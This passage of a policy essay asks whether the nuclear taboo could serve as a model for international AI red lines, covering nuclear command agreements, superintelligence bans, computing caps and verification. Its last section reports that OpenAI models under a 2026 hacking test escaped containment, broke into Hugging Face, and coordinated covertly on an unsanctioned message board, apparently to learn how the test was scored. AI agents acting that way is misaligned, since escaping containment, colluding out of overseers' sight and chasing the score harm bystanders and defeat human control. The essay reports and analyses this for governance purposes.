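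A breach of either rule would be hard to recognise. A government that found an intruder in its nuclear command network might not know whether a person had ordered the attack, an AI system had exceeded its instructions or somebody else had hijacked it. Jiang therefore proposes a military hotline, so that one side could tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts the value of the existing crisis hotline. Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023, and Freeman writes that they will not talk until the leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. An automated exchange of cyberattacks could be over by then. Even a prompt denial would prove little, because a government that had ordered the attack could blame its AI.

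Unclear wording is also a problem. The organisers of the Global Call say the United States and China have already agreed to the principle in their nuclear example. But that example covers "critical command-and-control decisions" as well as launch authority, whereas Biden and Xi's 2024 statement covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, people also often conflate the American terms NC2, which means the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, and NC3, which also includes communications. Jiang wants both governments to define "meaningful human control" so that they can't use the same phrase to justify different degrees of autonomy.

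### Behaviour that developers would have to rule out

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together Chinese and Western scientists. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a 2024 meeting in Beijing, would make developers responsible for showing that their systems will not cross a red line. Developers could do this through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

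Some supporters of the Global Call acknowledge how difficult this is. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, compares possible prohibitions on self-replication and "power-seeking". Testers can look for self-replication because it involves identifiable actions. Power-seeking is much vaguer, because a system that acquires more computing power may only be doing its job efficiently. The article recommends describing one case that is clearly acceptable and another that clearly isn't, then using further cases to narrow the grey area between them.

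Even if a red line is well defined, developers must still show that their systems will stay within it. According to the article, developers of today's language models probably cannot do this, because nobody fully understands how the models reach their answers and people keep finding prompts that get around the safeguards. The article's position is that society should still set the required level of safety according to the danger. Regulators of nuclear power already do this, since an operator must show that an accident is extremely unlikely before starting a reactor, even if nobody yet knows how to build one that safe.

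That is a reasonable principle for a catastrophic risk, but it makes the proposal much more radical than it first appears. If developers can't supply the proof, a strict ban on a behaviour becomes a ban on releasing most current models. The leading companies made a milder commitment at a summit in Seoul in 2024. They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", and each company has so far written its own thresholds.

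### Prohibiting superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a one-sentence statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and controllably. The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

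*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists first signatories as far apart politically as Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser. The statement soon had more than 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

This is the only one of the main proposals that chiefly restricts building a kind of system, so it would apply before anyone could misuse the system or lose control of it. But the statement gives no test for a breach. Companies improve their models step by step, and a developer could honestly say at each step that the next model would still fall short of superintelligence. The statement also doesn't say who would measure scientific consensus or public support.

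Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), an opinion article, calls the proposed ban futile and potentially dangerous. The most serious form of this objection is that a ban restrains only those who obey it. Trump has warned that broad restraints could hand China an advantage, and a company that stops alone may lose business to a competitor. In early 2026, for example, Anthropic refused to drop restrictions on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million Pentagon contract, but its refusal did not bind any other developer. Supporters of red lines answer that this is why they want a treaty, since a company could not escape the rules by moving if every country had the same ones. This answers the objection for companies, but governments would still have to catch a state that cheated in secret.

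### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must "draw a line in the sand". The principle he wants them to accept is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an agreement called the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

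- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene
- developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of "bad actors"

Despite Burnham's language, these are mostly duties to disclose and supervise. An incident report or an outside check would reveal a breach, but the British government has not said what would happen next. Its AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

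Taken literally, the principle that humans must always keep control of AI would demand more than the guardrails do. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. If nobody can show how to keep control of those systems, the safest way to comply would be to stop building them for now. Burnham has not proposed that, and Britain will put international agreement before its own AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

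### Treaties as the model

Supporters of the Global Call draw on weapons treaties rather than the tradition of nuclear non-use, which does not appear on the call's website. To show that rivals can agree, the organisers cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. Their model for enforcement is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants. They would have a similar body check AI systems, while national governments license advanced systems and punish violations.

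The best example given by proponents of AI red lines is the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors oversaw the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention is a weaker example because it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining.

The organisers also point to the bans on landmines and nuclear weapons as proof that "determined coalitions of middle powers and civil society" can make binding law without the strongest military powers. They can, but a treaty like the 2017 nuclear ban would do little about frontier AI if the countries that build it did not join. The Manchester Compact has the same weakness. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that Britain needs the United States and China on board.

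### What governments have agreed

The United States and China prefer to deal with each other. At their September 2026 summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue on what the White House calls "Super Intelligence" and to a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese account of the meeting affirmed that AI "must be kept under human control". Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that these arrangements include no enforcement or verification. They are confidence-building measures meant to reduce misunderstanding, and would not restrain either country's AI development.

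The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported before the meeting that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the dialogue to cover shared testing methods and a direct alert channel. Afterwards he said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement covers far more than nuclear weapons, but "involved" is weaker than "in control", since it would include an officer who approves a machine's list of targets without reading it.

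| Limit | What it covers | How a breach would come to light | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Certain uses, outside military and security work | Investigation by national authorities | Law in the EU |
| American and Chinese leaders' statements, 2024 and 2026 | Human role in nuclear and other military decisions | No agreed method | Political statements, not binding |
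| Manchester Compact | Human control, disclosure and outside checks | Incident reports and independent experts | Britain seeks agreement in 2027 |
| Sisson's and Jiang's proposals | AI in nuclear decisions and in attacks on nuclear command | Investigation after an incident, with a hotline | Urged; neither government has publicly endorsed them |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Uses and behaviours still to be chosen | Audits and an international inspection body | Urged |
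| Superintelligence statement | Building superintelligence | Not specified | Urged |

*Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania research centre Perry World House, suggests that governments may find it easier to agree about AI in nuclear systems than about other AI or nuclear questions. The record so far supports this. Neither government gives up much by promising not to let a machine start a nuclear war, since neither has shown any wish to. Limiting AI that analyses intelligence or warns of an attack would mean giving up more, because both want such AI and are adding it to their systems.

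## Which features of the taboo could transfer to AI?

The nuclear taboo forbids using nuclear weapons but not owning them. Many proposed red lines for AI would forbid building certain systems at all, and the nuclear precedent for that is less encouraging. In June 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, which would have had an international body take over all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union replied with its own plan, and the talks had failed by the end of the year. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined" because the two powers distrusted each other and had conflicting interests. The belief that nuclear use is wrong spread only after governments had failed to stop each other from building the weapons.

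Nuclear restraint was also easier because the weapons deter without being used. A government that never fires a warhead still gets most of what it wanted, but a developer that trains a powerful model and leaves it switched off has wasted its money. Zaidi and Dafoe add that more nuclear weapons bring little strategic value once a state can be sure of retaliating, while AI has no obvious point at which more of it stops being useful.

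*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most concern secrecy, deterrence, treaties, inspection or the safety of power plants, and the norm against nuclear use gets little attention. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it may show that a policy that worked for nuclear technology would fail for AI.

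### Three possible lines

The table applies seven features of the nuclear case to three possible prohibitions. The first would bar governments from letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The second would bar developers from letting AI improve itself without human direction. The third would cap the amount of computation used to train any one model.

| Feature | AI decides on nuclear launch | AI improves itself undirected | Training above a computing cap |
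|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no line | At the extreme, but blurred where AI advises | No, human direction shrinks by degrees | Yes on paper, but the number dates quickly |
| Breach that everyone can see | No | No | Only to inspectors with access |
| Remembered catastrophe | Borrowed from Hiroshima | None | None |
| Few actors, each with central control | Yes | Few leading developers, imperfect control | Few for now |
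| High cost, little everyday benefit | Mostly | No | No |
| Decades of restraint | Apparently, but in secret | No | No |
| Movement that stigmatised the act | Many governments, little mass protest | Beginning | Hardly |

### Where the line would run

Schelling argued that "no nuclear weapons" works as a limit partly because no limited amount of nuclear use stands out as a place to stop. The limit also has a physical marker, since an explosion either involves a nuclear reaction or does not. AI has no such boundary, whereas *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) describes nuclear energy as a well-defined set of techniques that need specific materials.

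A ban on letting AI decide to launch would be less clear-cut, because AI could influence the decision without making it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a report on a February meeting of more than 60 specialists, lists eight roles that AI could play in nuclear forces, from predicting repairs to advising the president. For directing forces alone, the participants saw uses ranging from sturdier communications to fully automated launch. Everyone would recognise fully automated launch as a breach, but it is harder to say whether the ban is breached when a president has ten minutes to respond to an AI system's warning and approves the response that another AI system recommends.

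The number of connected systems makes this worse. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command systems, according to the Arms Control Association, and many ordinary military networks feed into them. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su and Chernavski, 2025) therefore urges governments to work out how much control the "human in the loop" must have. The recent understanding between Trump and Xi does not specify this. AsiaOne quoted the treasury secretary as saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", which leaves both governments to decide what counts as major.

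Self-improvement has no such recognisable extreme until very late. *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* (Garton Ash, 2026) describes it as the point at which AI trains each successive model. A company could get there gradually, without anyone there being able to say on which day human direction ended. An engineer might at first choose the experiments and let a model write the code, then approve experiments that the model proposes, and eventually approve them in batches without reading them.

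A computing cap looks like the clearest of the three because it is a number. Regulators already use such numbers to decide which developers have extra duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and California's law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Neither law forbids training above its threshold. A power of ten is easy to remember and might serve as a focal point, but more than one can stand out, as these two laws show.

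Governments would also have to keep lowering the cap on computing, whereas nobody has ever had to update the definition of a nuclear explosion. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability every year. After three years, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations to train would take 1.25 × 10²⁵, so developers could build it while staying well under a cap meant to prevent it. Each time governments negotiated a lower cap, there would be another opportunity to ask for exceptions.

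### Whether anyone would notice

A leader considering the first use of a nuclear weapon knows that the whole world would find out within hours. Allies, voters and enemies could then react, and much of the evidence for the taboo consists of leaders worrying about how those groups would react.

A government could hand nuclear launch authority to software without outsiders noticing. After a launch, investigators could establish what had exploded, but perhaps not whether a person had given the order. AI self-improvement would take place inside a company's data centres, and even the company's staff might disagree about whether it had begun.

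Computing is the most promising of the three because it needs hardware. Hatz describes proposals to control advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, much as inspectors control uranium. Sastry and colleagues, who developed this idea in detail, acknowledge that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it, a problem with no real nuclear counterpart. Baker, also covered in Hatz's review, thinks verification could still become about as manageable as it was for nuclear arms control if governments focus on chips and develop the methods in time.

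A data centre with 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, could pass 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. But it might draw a similar amount of power by answering customers' questions for a month. A satellite could find the building but not show which of the two it was doing, so inspectors would need the operator's records or monitoring devices on the chips. They could then catch a violation and report it, as they do under a treaty. The public would have to rely on that report, whereas people knew about the bombing of Hiroshima without inspectors.

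### Who could cross it, and what they would gain

Nine governments can order a nuclear strike, and each has elaborate arrangements to prevent anyone else from ordering one. A ban on AI launch decisions would have the large advantage of applying to the same nine governments. The other two lines would apply to companies. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists meeting noted that states developed nuclear weapons and still control them, while private firms pay for most AI research and governments struggle to keep up. Few firms can afford to train the largest models, but the cost of matching last year's model keeps falling.

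Control inside those firms is also weaker than control over a warhead. A coded lock guards against a thief or a disobedient crew, but an AI agent may itself find a way around its restrictions while pursuing a task its developer set, and so cross a line that no person decided to cross. A taboo works on people who feel guilt or fear blame. Payne suggests that the nuclear taboo may depend partly on visceral reactions to images of Hiroshima, which AI systems might not fully inherit. Developers can train a model to refuse certain actions, but that restraint would depend on their training methods rather than on fear of disgrace.

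The gains from crossing the line differ even more between nuclear weapons and AI. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that governments want to limit a weapon when its perceived horribleness outweighs its perceived military value, and that limits must also be clear to succeed. Nuclear weapons fit the first condition well because presidents kept finding that there were few good targets for them and that using them would anger allies.

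Governments would also lose fairly little by giving up automated launch. Its main military attraction is that a country could retaliate even after an attack had killed its leader, but governments can get much the same assurance by giving officers authority to launch in advance. One panellist at the February meeting also argued that the slowness of human decisions and diplomacy helps to calm a nuclear crisis, and that a machine would remove that delay.

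Self-improvement and larger training runs are poor candidates for a taboo. Nobody makes money by firing a nuclear weapon, but AI companies earn more from each better model, including those developed on the way to a prohibited system. Governments also see military and economic advantages in better models. Garton Ash identifies competition between companies and between the United States and China as the two main obstacles to slowing down. More than a thousand insiders at leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have signed a letter asking for a deliberate slowdown. They have kept building, presumably because a company that stopped alone would mostly lose ground to its competitors.

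### Restraint, protest and the United Nations

In 1964 President Johnson could point to nineteen years without nuclear use. A future leader might similarly point out that no government is known to have given a computer sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, and that even the Soviet Perimeter system had a crew. But this record is weaker than the one Johnson cited, because outsiders cannot check it.

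Current practice works against the other two lines. Developers have trained larger models almost every year and given AI more of the work of building the next ones. If this continues for another decade, people will be used to what the prohibition was supposed to prevent.

Campaigners have made the most progress on nuclear command. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, according to the United Nations. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from the Singapore research school RSIS, points out that no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss it among themselves first. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored AI's possible benefits for command systems.

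These objections are not a defence of automated launch, which governments have disavowed fairly easily, though without formal commitments, according to Perry World House. The resolution may therefore have the same effect as the General Assembly's early resolutions against nuclear weapons, which set a standard that the nuclear powers opposed but had to keep responding to.

The United States has become less willing to accept such standards for AI in general. It supported a resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed a similar one a year later. The American delegation said the second resolution risked "creating a global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

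People who protested against nuclear tests in the 1950s feared fallout in their children's milk and had no personal use for nuclear weapons, whereas many of the people who now worry about AI also use it at work or for their children's homework. A popular movement may get them to condemn particular acts, such as letting a machine choose whom to kill, but it will be harder to stigmatise a larger version of a familiar product.

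### How much resemblance does a taboo need?

Some objections to the comparison also apply to the nuclear case. A line does not have to coincide with a jump in danger. Armies have set off conventional explosions larger than the smallest nuclear ones, and the firebreak survived. So the similar danger of models just above and just below a computing cap is not a decisive argument against the cap.

A taboo can form in less than a decade. Dulles was already complaining about the nuclear one in 1953. Political possibilities can also change quickly. Zaidi and Dafoe find that after 1944 officials seriously considered ideas that would normally have looked naive, including giving up the US nuclear monopoly. Hatz cites Matthijs Maas and others who argue that norms and communities of experts may still help where inspectors cannot verify an agreement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate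 Military AI Risks* (2026) calls nuclear policy a satisfactory template for AI, but says humanity cannot yet carry out AI arms control safely.

The nuclear line's disregard for size would be hard to transfer to AI. That line could apply to weapons of any size because fission leaves evidence, whereas a computing cap rests only on a number. The taboo was young when Dulles complained about it, but it followed the destruction of two cities, and AI has had no equivalent event. Zaidi and Dafoe expect many people to find AI's accident risks subtle, theoretical or fantastic, and several of the scholars in Hatz's review note that governments broadly agreed on the nuclear danger after Hiroshima but do not agree on the danger from AI.

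A prohibition on AI launch decisions has the best prospects, largely because it would extend the nuclear taboo to a new case. Leaders already think of nuclear use as exceptional, so they don't need a separate catastrophe to persuade them that a machine should not order it. The other two proposals are more like licensing nuclear plants or controlling nuclear materials, which depend on inspectors and penalties and can work without moral revulsion. The Federation of American Scientists recommends building norms step by step and warns against assuming that an AI version of the non-proliferation system would be easy to create.

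### Could the Hugging Face break-in play Hiroshima's part?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. The models attacked the systems around the test, escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an unusually automated attack, and OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). In August METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

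Booth reports that observers called the Hugging Face incident the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long feared. OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot" (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World*). One of the independent investigators, writing in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, thought it might be the last such warning.

The breach has serious weaknesses as a formative event. The immediate damage was limited, and nobody has pictures of victims. It was also hard to recognise. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible, whereas Truman announced the atomic bomb within a day of using it.

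People also disagree about what happened. *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to restrict the agents properly, that they followed a logical path to an outside server, and that commentators then inflated this into proof of the technology's power. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) objects to calling the agents "rogue" because the word draws attention away from the company's decisions. This is a good point about responsibility. But if the public concludes that one company was careless, it will probably demand better precautions from that company, not a prohibition on a kind of AI.

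The official response has mostly gone that way. The White House at first said it was monitoring the incident (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*). By early November a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general had opened inquiries, and on 16 November California sued OpenAI over what it called inadequate safeguards. Three days later, in Shenzhen, President Trump spoke against global AI rules.

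A worse event might not produce a prohibition either. Garton Ash cites a Chatham House paper which argues that governments will coordinate on AI only after a major crisis, and he thinks even that is too hopeful. The history of nuclear weapons lends his pessimism some support. Soon after Hiroshima most Americans approved of the bombing, the Baruch Plan had failed by the end of 1946, and the world's arsenals grew for another four decades. The city's destruction became an argument against using nuclear weapons only as survivors, campaigners and governments made that case.

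A closer nuclear parallel to the break-in may be the 1954 hydrogen bomb test whose fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat. That test also got out of its makers' control and harmed bystanders, and people far from the Pacific had reason to think they could be harmed next. The protests that followed helped end testing in the atmosphere but did not stop governments from building more bombs.
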